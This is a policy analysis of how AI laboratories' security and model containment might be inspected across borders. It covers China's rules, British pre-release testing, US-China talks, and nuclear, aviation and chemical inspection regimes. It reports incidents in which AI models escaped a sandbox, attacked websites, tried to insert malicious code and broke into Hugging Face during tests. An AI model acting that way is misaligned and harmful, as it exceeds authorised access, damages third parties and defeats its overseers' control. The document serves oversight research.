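The Chinese government regards its system as stricter than American self-regulation. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said in September that China gives equal weight to development and security and keeps improving its laws and standards (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). This view has some basis, because a Chinese company can't launch a chatbot by relying only on its own safety framework, or revise its legal duties when a competitor gets ahead. Since November 2025, most network operators in China have also had to report sufficiently serious cybersecurity incidents to provincial regulators within four hours, while California allows 15 days for critical safety incidents. Chinese police can also enter premises, which California's SB 53 does not allow.

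The Standard reports that China has not proposed embedding independent monitors in AI companies. A defender of the system could reasonably argue that it doesn't need them, because an official with legal powers has less reason to please the company than a paid assessor does.

The claim that China is stricter is probably right for public services but unproven for training and internal tests. The filing process focuses on content, the protection scheme has no special rules for model weights, and the mandatory standard for agents is still a draft. Officials have strong powers to inspect, but no public record shows whether they use them on research clusters.

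The larger problem is that foreign governments can't see the results. The CAC publishes the names of filed services but not their test scores or the weaknesses that reviewers found. Assessment reports under the protection scheme go to the operator and the police. An official in London can learn that a DeepSeek chatbot has a filing number but not whether anyone has tested the machines DeepSeek uses to train its models.

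The EU's AI Office also keeps companies' reports confidential, and OpenAI redacts what its assessors publish, so secrecy is not unique to China. But METR and Redwood could tell the public what they had been unable to examine, while a licensed Chinese assessment firm has no comparable public role. A foreign government may also doubt that Chinese officials would reveal a failure at a company whose success the state wants. Beijing has the same reason to doubt American officials. This is partly why Chinese and Western researchers are now studying verification together, as in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026).

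China could reduce the problem by publishing the protection level of each large developer's training clusters and the date of the last outside test, much as Google DeepMind publishes its target security levels. This would not require opening a laboratory to anyone. Foreign officials would still have to trust the assessor, but they would know which attackers each cluster is supposed to withstand.

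## Britain's testing institute and the US–China dialogue

Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models before their release, and the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. These are the strongest forms of cooperation between governments so far, but neither lets anyone check how a laboratory in another country guards its weights or contains its models.

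### What the British institute may test

Britain set up the institute in 2023, after the first international summit on AI safety. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. Its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*.

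The large American developers give the institute early access voluntarily, as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* explains. A company can decline, or offer one model and withhold the next. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, for example, but not Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1.

Because the access is to models, it can show how strong the developer's containment needs to be, but not how strong it is or who can copy the weights. The same is true of foreign tests of China's open-weight models.

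Britain could inspect one major laboratory, Google DeepMind, without another government's permission. The company is based in London, so Parliament could give officials a legal right to enter its offices and examine its test environments there. This right would not cover Google's data centres abroad, but it would be firmer than relying on the company's consent. According to NDTV Profit, some British politicians want stricter regulation, though their main concern is American developers.

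### The institute's own containment problem

In July 2026, the institute tested models with internet access and, as in OpenAI's cyber tests, with their safeguards switched off. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 test runs. According to Reporter.gr, the institute disclosed in August that the models involved came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that their actions included attacks on websites and attempts to insert malicious code.

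About 8 per cent of the runs therefore included something the testers had not authorised. Anthropic's search of its own records found intrusions into real organisations in about one run in 23,500. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the institute gave its models a connection and removed their restraints, whereas most of Anthropic's runs presumably gave the models no way to reach outside systems. The institute also counted attempts as well as successful intrusions. The British figure is more useful for estimating what happens when the other protections are missing.

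The tests also exposed a weakness at the institute. Its models had permission to use the internet, so they could get online without escaping. Containing a model in such a test means letting it reach the sites it needs while stopping it from attacking them, which is much harder than cutting off its internet access. The institute had a different problem in August, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past one of its sandboxes.

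The institute deserves credit for publishing its results. But outsiders now know about its failures mainly from its own account, as they do with the companies it tests. A company that lends the institute an unreleased model with the safeguards removed would reasonably want to know who checks the institute's environments, and so would a government worried about which systems the model might attack.

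### Washington blocks early access and then restores it

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the British institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. According to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to American and international partners as soon as possible.

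Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and the developers were American companies. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Such a policy is hard to reconcile with the institute's early access to Astra, unless American officials had already finished with that model or the policy was newer than the official implied.

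The security reason has some merit. A model that can find unknown software flaws is a hacking tool, and a government that gets it first can repair its own systems before anyone else looks for flaws in them. The institute's August disclosure also shows that giving it access to a model carries some risk, although the American official is not known to have cited this. But American laboratories had worse accidents with the same kinds of model, and a rule that delays a skilled outside tester may also delay the discovery of a dangerous flaw. Waiting a few days for an American review would do little harm, but if the wait lasted until release, the British institute could no longer test the model beforehand.

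Britain's government played down the dispute in public and lobbied to end it. The Telegraph reported on Sunday 11 October that the White House had reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced the next day that the institute would be able to test the latest models. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for getting ministers and technology executives talking. The press accounts don't mention any terms, such as how long before release Britain will receive a model or whether American officials will still go first.

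About 40 days passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the reversal. No company broke a promise. The White House made a request and does not seem to have needed a legal order. OpenAI and Anthropic had to weigh their relationship with the institute against the risk of angering their own government. Britain had nothing to enforce, so it lobbied to get its access back, and it could lose that access again if the White House made another request.

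Narayan seems to agree. When asked how durable the arrangement was, he said that anyone reliant on another country's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The European Commission is in a stronger position because it can order an evaluation and fine a company that refuses. Britain's approach has arguably produced more testing so far, since the Commission gained those powers only in August and the institute has tested models for years. But the institute depends on the goodwill of both the company and Washington, and it may lose access when a model is especially dangerous and an outside test would be most valuable.

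### What the network of institutes has tested

Other countries have similar institutes, and in November 2024 they formed an international network. Its ten founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In their first joint exercise, members ran the same kinds of test on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, covering general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. Exercises in 2025 covered safety in more languages and then the behaviour of agents, including whether they leak sensitive information, help with fraud or can carry out cyberattacks. This work makes results easier to compare across borders, because two institutes can get different scores from the same model if they give it different instructions or a different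 number of attempts.

None of those exercises concerned laboratory security. The members tested models from their own offices, and none of them inspected a developer's research clusters or tried to get out of its test environments. Without access to any laboratory, the network could agree on a standard test for sandboxes, in which a fixed model tries to escape for a fixed number of hours. Each government could then run the test at home and report results that the others would understand. The members could start with their own sandboxes.

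### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in May 2024 and then went more than two years without another, according to the Tsinghua University scholar Xiao in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, shortly before the leaders' next summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

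At the summit in Washington, the United States and China set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's wording is almost the same, but it refers to AI where the White House refers to "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use that term. The difference may be only branding, but the two governments could also disagree about which systems the talks cover.

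Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether "incident" covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. When the leaders were about to meet again in mid-November, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

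Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American preparations for the talks. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems.

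An exchange on testing could improve containment directly, because most of the known breakouts happened during tests. An American official could explain why a shared package server is dangerous, and a Chinese official could describe how Alibaba's firewall exposed an agent's hidden connection. Neither would have to reveal a model's weights or training methods. But each government would have to take the other's word that its laboratories had adopted the advice.

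American officials have also set limits on what the talks may become. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi's public remarks instead emphasized a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports.

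### What an alert would be worth

The best argument for the channel is that it could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche writes that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not deliberate. A quick call might prevent retaliation, so the channel has value even though it includes no laboratory inspections.

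However, a government can't use the channel to warn of an incident until the developer has detected it. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July, but OpenAI didn't learn that it was responsible until 20 July. If the victim had been a power company in Shanghai, the US government would probably have had nothing to report for the first nine days, and might have denied American involvement in good faith.

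Governments also need developers to tell them about incidents. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. The legal force of this requirement is unclear, but it would give Washington more information to pass on. Beijing may hear of some incidents sooner because it has a four-hour reporting rule for network operators.

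The receiving government would then have to decide whether to believe the alert. A state that had ordered an attack could claim that an agent had escaped from a test, and an official couldn't tell from the message alone whether that was true. Test logs, the agent's instructions and the time at which staff noticed the problem would help, but these are the records that laboratories and governments least want to give a rival. The agreement as described does not oblige either side to share them, so an alert would be weak evidence about containment because it comes from an interested party.

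The channel is even less suited to dealing with stolen weights. If someone copied an unreleased American model, China would be among the first suspects, and American officials would be reluctant to tell Beijing what they knew about the thief's methods. The same would be true in reverse.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The main result on AI concerned military use. Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and in launching any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement may be important, but it has little bearing on how a laboratory protects or contains a model. It would also be very hard to verify, because someone observing a missile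 launch cannot tell whether a person or a program made the decision.

The leaders agreed on less about safety more broadly. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought at least minimal safeguards would be a good thing. Asked what these would be, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. The subjects the article lists from a joint declaration the two leaders adopted with Vladimir Putin include strategic stability, oil products and reform of the United Nations, but not AI.

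Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He is not known to have offered foreign officials any access to Chinese laboratories.

In a speech in Shenzhen, Trump acknowledged that AI had some bad elements that needed careful handling, Interfax-Ukraine reports. But he said the United States opposed "globalist" regulation, or anything else that could control or restrain AI, and would not let it happen. Read literally, this also rules out a bilateral agreement with inspections, since that would restrain American companies. But Trump had just accepted a limit on military use in talks with Xi, so his objection may be weaker when he negotiates the terms himself.

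Competition between the US and China makes an inspection agreement less likely. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the meeting. The day after the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official who thinks this way would probably treat a Chinese inspector as a spy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers anything like an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

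The table compares the terms of these arrangements as officials have described them. "Not stated" means the term does not appear in public accounts, though officials may have agreed on one in private.

| Arrangement | What remains undefined | Evidence shared | Inspection of laboratories abroad | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British testing of American models | Which models, and how early | The model, for testing | None | None; access is voluntary |
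| US–China dialogue | Which "risks and benefits" | Views and testing practices | None | Not stated |
| US–China incident channel | What counts as an incident | Alerts, with no stated duty to supply records | None | Not stated |
| US–China understanding on military AI | What counts as a "major" operation | Not stated | None | Not stated |

### The G20 and a Canadian proposal

Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Because the G20 includes the leading economies, it could in principle extend an agreement on AI beyond the two countries. However, Stan reports that the American hosts have asked the G20 not to govern AI. Progress is therefore more likely at the two leaders' own meeting. A modest but useful result would be for the two countries to agree on a definition of an incident and each name an office for its end of the channel.

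Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a more ambitious idea, an international "technology stability board". It would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models and provide a way to report incidents, according to Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. Canada belongs to both the G7 and the G20, where it could promote the plan. But the board would need either the American government's support or members willing to regulate American models without that support. The outline also leaves open whether the board could inspect a laboratory or would rely on what developers send it.

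Britain takes over the G20 presidency next year. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to make AI its main focus and to act as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The institute's technical knowledge makes Britain a credible candidate for that role, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has said that no country is better placed to lead on global regulation. But Burnham would be asking Trump to accept common standards while depending on him for early access to American models. If Burnham pushes hard enough to annoy the White House, the institute could lose that access, which gives Britain much of its influence.

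## International inspection of nuclear sites, aviation, chemicals and IT products

No government lets foreign inspectors into its AI laboratories, but most governments already accept outside checks on their nuclear material, chemical plants or aviation authorities. About 30 countries accept each other's security certificates for IT products. National practices have become more alike in parts of these fields, though showing that inspection caused this is much harder.

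### Nuclear material and the guards around it

Safeguards inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that governments are not diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. The agency also sends physical protection missions, which advise governments on keeping thieves and saboteurs out of nuclear sites. Governments have accepted far more scrutiny of their nuclear material than of security at these sites.

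Nuclear safeguards are based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. It requires countries without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers have no such duty, although each has voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspection. The United States and China, where most frontier AI developers are based, are among these five, so they have the lightest duties under the best-known inspection system.

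Each country declares what nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors compare the operator's records with their own measurements, seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces to check for traces of undeclared work. They aim to notice in time if roughly enough material for one bomb goes missing, which for plutonium means 8 kilograms. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities.

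IAEA inspection has probably made countries' nuclear accounting more alike, because every inspected country has to keep accounts that the same inspectors can check. But inspectors can only check material they know about. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the IAEA learned the programme's true size only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then drew up an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites, but only in countries that agree to it.

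The IAEA publishes its broad conclusions and keeps the details confidential. If a country breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. This did not stop North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The main treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material originally dealt mostly with international transport, and an amendment in force since 2016 extends it to sites within a country. The amended treaty makes each state entirely responsible for protecting its own material and sites, and creates no inspectorate. A government may invite an IAEA advisory mission, in which foreign experts review its rules, visit sites and recommend improvements. The IAEA has sent roughly a hundred such missions since the mid-1990s. Their reports are confidential unless the host publishes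 them, and a host that ignores the advice faces no penalty.

Governments remained responsible for guarding their own nuclear sites, partly because theft raises different concerns from those behind safeguards. Safeguards exist because a government might cheat, so other countries would not accept its word. A government is a likely victim of theft, however, so others can more easily believe that it wants good security. Details of alarms and response times would also help an attacker, and information about armed guards and threat intelligence is among the things governments least like to share.

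This also applies to model weights. The US government wants to protect American weights from Chinese spies even without inspections. It has a weaker motive to prevent a containment failure whose victims are abroad, so other countries have more reason to ask for inspections of containment than of security.

Countries generally control how their own nuclear sites are guarded, but some American supply agreements let US officials visit foreign sites that hold American nuclear material and check how well the host protects it. The host accepts these visits because it wants the material.

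### Inspectors who stay

Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The inspectors are government employees with offices at the plant, and they can watch the control room, follow repairs and read the operator's own records of problems. The NRC reassigns them after some years so that they don't get too close to the people they inspect.

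NRC inspectors' reports matter because the agency can act on them. According to Mitch and colleagues, it can change, suspend or revoke a plant's licence, and it carries out extra inspections at plants with repeated or serious problems. OpenAI's embedded assessors are not backed by any comparable power. The NRC publishes its safety inspection reports but withholds most security details.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite an example of two hostile powers accepting permanent surveillance. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This worked partly because missiles are too big to smuggle out, so the inspectors could watch the gate without seeing most of the factory's secrets. Watching the gate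 would not catch an AI model, which can leave a laboratory through a cable.

### Aviation authorities under audit

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards that its members must follow unless they notify it that their own rules differ. Its auditors examine governments, not airlines. According to ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*, they assess whether a state can supervise safety effectively and consistently, which includes having suitable laws, enough trained inspectors and a way to get known problems fixed.

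ICAO has run audits of aviation safety (preventing accidents) since 1999 and of aviation security (preventing deliberate attacks) since 2002. National authorities, including those of China and the United States, lend it many of its auditors. ICAO audited both countries' safety oversight in 2024 (ICAO 2025). Both therefore already let an international body examine one of their regulators, in a field with many commercial and military secrets.

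A country's ICAO audit score is the percentage of questions on which the auditors found it satisfactory. The average score was 67.71 per cent at the end of 2024 and rose to 69 per cent in 2025, according to The Bangladesh Monitor's *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes*. Between 2014 and 2024, scores rose by an average of 7.7 points across the audited areas. Among the elements of oversight, having qualified technical staff showed the largest gain, at 14.7 points.

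A higher average doesn't show that countries became more alike, since the best could have improved while the worst stayed the same. Among the results that changed in 2022–2024, 25 rose by an average of 11.16 points and 17 fell by an average of 16.98, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

Nigeria is one of the clearest cases of improvement. *Nigeria Records Improved Aviation Safety Performance* (Izuora, 2026) reports that the country's score rose from 70.12 per cent in 2023 to 91.45 per cent in April 2026. ICAO measured the second score on a validation mission, which checks whether a country has corrected the faults that auditors found earlier, so the audit quite plausibly prompted much of the work. New Zealand's score fell to 70.05 per cent in 2025, though the auditors found no significant safety issues there (Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand, 2026). The scores measure how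 well governments meet ICAO's standards for oversight, so they are not good evidence that flying is now much safer in Nigeria than in New Zealand.

It is even less certain that the audits reduced accidents. ICAO finds far fewer fatal accidents since 1999 than projected from earlier accident rates, but it credits the audits as only one of several efforts by governments, industry and itself. Its analysis does not compare countries that it audited early with similar countries that it audited later, which would be a better test.

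Some of the best evidence that outside scrutiny changes behaviour comes from ICAO's security audits. When auditors find a significant security concern, ICAO posts it on a secure portal that member governments can read. In 2022–2024, governments dealt with 17 preliminary concerns before ICAO posted them. The timing suggests that fear of exposure helped, though it doesn't prove it. At the end of 2024, 24 posted concerns in 11 countries remained unresolved.

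ICAO is more open about safety than about security. Its *Safety Audit Results* lets anyone compare countries' safety scores. ICAO's 2025 paper names the six countries, including Russia, with unresolved significant safety concerns, but not the 11 with security concerns.

ICAO cannot ground a country's airlines, but other governments that trust its audits can keep them out. After ICAO raised a serious safety concern about Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States later downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand overhauled its system, and ICAO withdrew the concern in 2017.

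The easiest way for a government to avoid an audit is to delay it. Governments asked ICAO to postpone about 30 per cent of its security audits in 2022–2024, often at short notice. ICAO completed only 36 full safety audits in those three years, and at that pace it would need more than 15 years to revisit all 187 countries it has audited so far. If a government repeatedly postpones a safety audit, ICAO can now formally demand information and eventually publish a concern.

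### Chemical plants and the inspection nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and gives the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) the right to inspect. Its 193 members must declare any weapons and certain industrial plants. Inspectors then visit to check the declarations.

*Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes how inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) look at buildings and equipment, read records, interview staff, take photographs and collect samples. They rely on spot checks because industry uses too many chemicals for too many purposes to account for every kilogram. Any outside laboratory that analyses their samples must regularly pass the OPCW's proficiency tests, so a government cannot dispute a result simply by saying that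 the chemists were incompetent.

These routine inspections are cooperative. The American Chemical Society counts more than 5,500 of them between 1997 and mid-2014, covering over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. OPCW inspectors also verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. The United States was the last to finish, in 2023. National practice did converge for declared weapons, though the treaty required this and inspectors confirmed it.

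National laws have also become more alike, though inspections helped less with this. In 2013, 97 members still had to adopt measures to implement the treaty fully, according to Trapp. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) counts 63 without complete basic laws, including 27 that have reported none. The two counts may not use the same criteria, and both rely on information from the governments themselves, but the improvement is large. Trapp attributes much of it to deadlines, legal help and persistent reminders.

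The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a much stronger tool for suspected cheating, the challenge inspection, which any member may demand at any place in another member's territory. Under *Article IX*, the host may get as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive at the border. It cannot refuse, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote to do so within 12 hours.

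No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the United States spent years accusing Iran of breaking the treaty. When new reports of chemical attacks in Syria emerged in 2014, the OPCW instead set up a fact-finding mission with the Syrian government's consent. Trapp thinks that members feared the political risks of a challenge, and that a failed challenge could have discredited the procedure. The OPCW's Executive Council had also agreed that inspectors should visit any suspicious Syrian site that a member named, but no member ever used that right.

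The treaty's text suggests further reasons why countries avoid requesting challenge inspections. A country that requests one must explain its suspicion, which may expose its spies or satellites. If the inspectors find nothing, the Council examines whether the request was an abuse and may make the accuser pay for the inspection. The accuser might also expect a challenge to one of its own military sites in return. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments rarely challenge a violator that a great power protects, as Russia protected Syria.

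*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection in 2018 instead of launching airstrikes. Even unused, the right to request an inspection may deter some cheating, because a government can't be sure that nobody will ever use it. But this effect is impossible to measure, and it presumably weakens each time nobody requests an inspection in a serious case.

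The treaty's penalties also depend on politics. The Council can demand that a country correct a problem, and the full membership can restrict the country's rights or refer the case to the UN Security Council. In 2020 the OPCW's investigators held Syria's government forces responsible for chemical attacks, the first such finding against a member, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Members suspended Syria's voting rights the following year, four years after the attacks. Russian vetoes had already ended an earlier joint investigation with the UN.

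### Security certificates for IT products

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. A manufacturer states what its product protects and against which threats. A licensed laboratory tests those claims, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Under a recognition arrangement that began around 2000, other members accept the certificate without repeating the evaluation.

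Members can do this because experts from other member countries periodically examine each certification body to see whether it applies the standard properly. A body that does badly can lose recognition for its certificates. The public can read the manufacturer's security claims and a summary report, but the detailed test results normally stay confidential. China and Russia do not belong to the arrangement.

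The standard's seven assurance levels describe how deeply evaluators examined a product. The arrangement originally covered levels 1 to 4. Since 2014 it has generally covered only levels 1 and 2, unless the evaluation follows a detailed profile that members have agreed for that type of product. At level 2, evaluators review a basic description of the design, repeat some of the manufacturer's tests and look for weaknesses that an attacker with modest skill could exploit.

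Recognition stops there because deeper evaluations depend more on judgement. Two laboratories that run the same listed tests should get similar results, but the result of a months-long search for subtle flaws in source code depends on the skill of the staff, which a foreign government can't easily assess. Governments also prefer their own agencies to examine products that protect state secrets. Some European countries recognise each other's certificates at higher levels, particularly for smart cards, where their laboratories have long experience and work closely together.

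Experience with Common Criteria suggests that countries may struggle to accept each other's certificates of strong laboratory security. Checking that a laboratory can stop the most capable states, the goal of SL5, requires open-ended attacks by experts, the kind of testing that Common Criteria members have found hardest to accept from each other. Common Criteria certificates also apply to a particular version of a product, which would be hard to replicate for a laboratory because its test environments change all the time.

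| Regime | Legal basis | What outsiders see | What they publish | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Treaty and an agreement with each country | Material, accounts, declared sites; more under the Additional Protocol | Broad conclusions | Report to the Security Council |
| IAEA physical protection missions | Invitation | Rules and sites that the host opens | Nothing, unless the host agrees | Recommendations |
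| ICAO audits | Treaty and an agreement on audits | The national regulator, its records and some of its work | Safety scores; security concerns go only to governments | Pressure, and other countries' restrictions on flights |
| OPCW inspections | Treaty | Declared sites; any site after a challenge | Mostly totals and findings on major cases | Council demands, loss of rights, referral to the UN |
| Common Criteria | Arrangement between government agencies | The product, its design documents and tests | Certificates and summary reports | No certificate, or loss of recognition for the certifier |

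### What made security rules stick in American industries

The regimes that Mitch and colleagues reviewed provide evidence about when companies follow a common standard, but because they are all American, not about whether countries converge. Self-assessment worked poorly. For years the US health department mostly let hospitals and insurers judge their own protection of patient records. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department also accepted contractors' own statements about their security until audits in 2019 found missing login protections and poor handling of sensitive information. It now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment.

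Enforcement also depended on legal power. An industry body ran voluntary reliability and security standards for the electricity grid, but some companies didn't fully follow them, and the body asked for stronger authority. In 2005, Congress gave it the power to penalise companies. The regulator of high-risk chemical plants lost its power to enforce security rules when the law behind them expired in 2023.

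A regime can also have good rules but too few people to enforce them. The number of investigators for the health rules fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose sharply. Delays in approving cloud services led some government agencies to use unapproved ones. In the payment card industry, some approved scanning tools missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious security holes still received certificates.

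Regulators rarely used their harshest penalties. They usually gave a company a plan and a deadline for fixing its faults, and reserved fines or the loss of a licence for serious or repeated violations. This probably encourages companies to be honest about problems, provided they believe they will be penalised if they do nothing.

These findings concern whether companies adopt security measures. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on security performance to say which regime best prevents breaches. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem, because it could count locked doors and passed tests much more easily than the thefts they prevented.

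### What would work at an AI laboratory

ICAO's approach of auditing the regulator is the one best suited to AI. An international team could check whether a national authority has the staff, legal powers and methods to inspect its own developers, without seeing a model's weights. Such an authority would have to exist first, and the EU's AI Office is the closest existing example.

Inspections should also be routine. ICAO audits and visits to declared chemical sites apply to everyone, so no government has to accuse another. A right to demand a special inspection is also worth having, but the OPCW's experience suggests that governments would hesitate to use it, especially against the United States or China. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose automatic triggers.

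Some of these inspection methods would need little change for AI laboratories. The rules could let developers cover up unrelated secrets during inspections, as chemical plants may. An international body could test assessment teams by giving each a practice environment with hidden weaknesses and seeing how many it finds, much as the OPCW tests its laboratories. Because there are few frontier developers, stationing resident inspectors with them would cost far less in total than doing so at the 1,300 facilities under IAEA safeguards.

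Nuclear safeguards center on counting material, since a theft of plutonium leaves less in the store. Counting would not reveal that someone had copied model weights, because the originals would still be there. Inspectors would have to look for evidence of the copying itself, in logs that an intruder or an AI agent may have altered.

Evidence can also disappear faster at an AI developer than at a chemical site. Chemical residues can last for weeks, which is longer than the 108 hours a host may take to give a challenge inspection team access to the site after the team arrives at the border. An AI developer could delete a test environment and its logs in minutes. Short-notice inspections would therefore help only if the developer already had to store its logs somewhere it couldn't change them.

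An AI inspectorate would struggle to keep up with the technology and to hire people who understand it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Borrowing staff from national agencies, as ICAO does, would ease the shortage. But ICAO can draw on dozens of aviation authorities, whereas few governments have many people who could find a flaw in OpenAI's test environment.

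Governments have repeatedly been more willing to share information about accidents than about defences against attackers. ICAO publishes safety scores but restricts security findings, and the NRC does much the same. If AI follows this pattern, international inspection has a better chance with containment than with weight security. Governments could compare how quickly laboratories notice a staged escape without revealing who guards the weights. The two wouldn't be fully separate, because details of a test environment's weak points would also help a thief. For weight security, governments may accept no more than they do for nuclear guards, which is an invited visit and a confidential report.

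## Designs for inspecting AI laboratories across borders

The main designs for inspecting AI laboratories in other countries were mostly meant to help the United States and China agree on limits to AI training or use and verify each other's compliance. They were not written to check security and containment. An inspector who can tell whether a company is training a forbidden model may not notice that a test environment is connected to the internet, so each design needs to be reassessed for this purpose.

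### Foreign inspectors inside the laboratory

The simplest design relies on people. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary from 5 August, proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. It would work roughly like this:

1. Each government admits the other's inspectors to its frontier developers and their data centres.
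2. The inspectors get read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the company's chips are doing.
3. They question staff, examine equipment and use AI systems to search the records for possible violations.
4. To look for hidden projects, the two governments compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips that companies have declared. They also check satellite images and electricity use.

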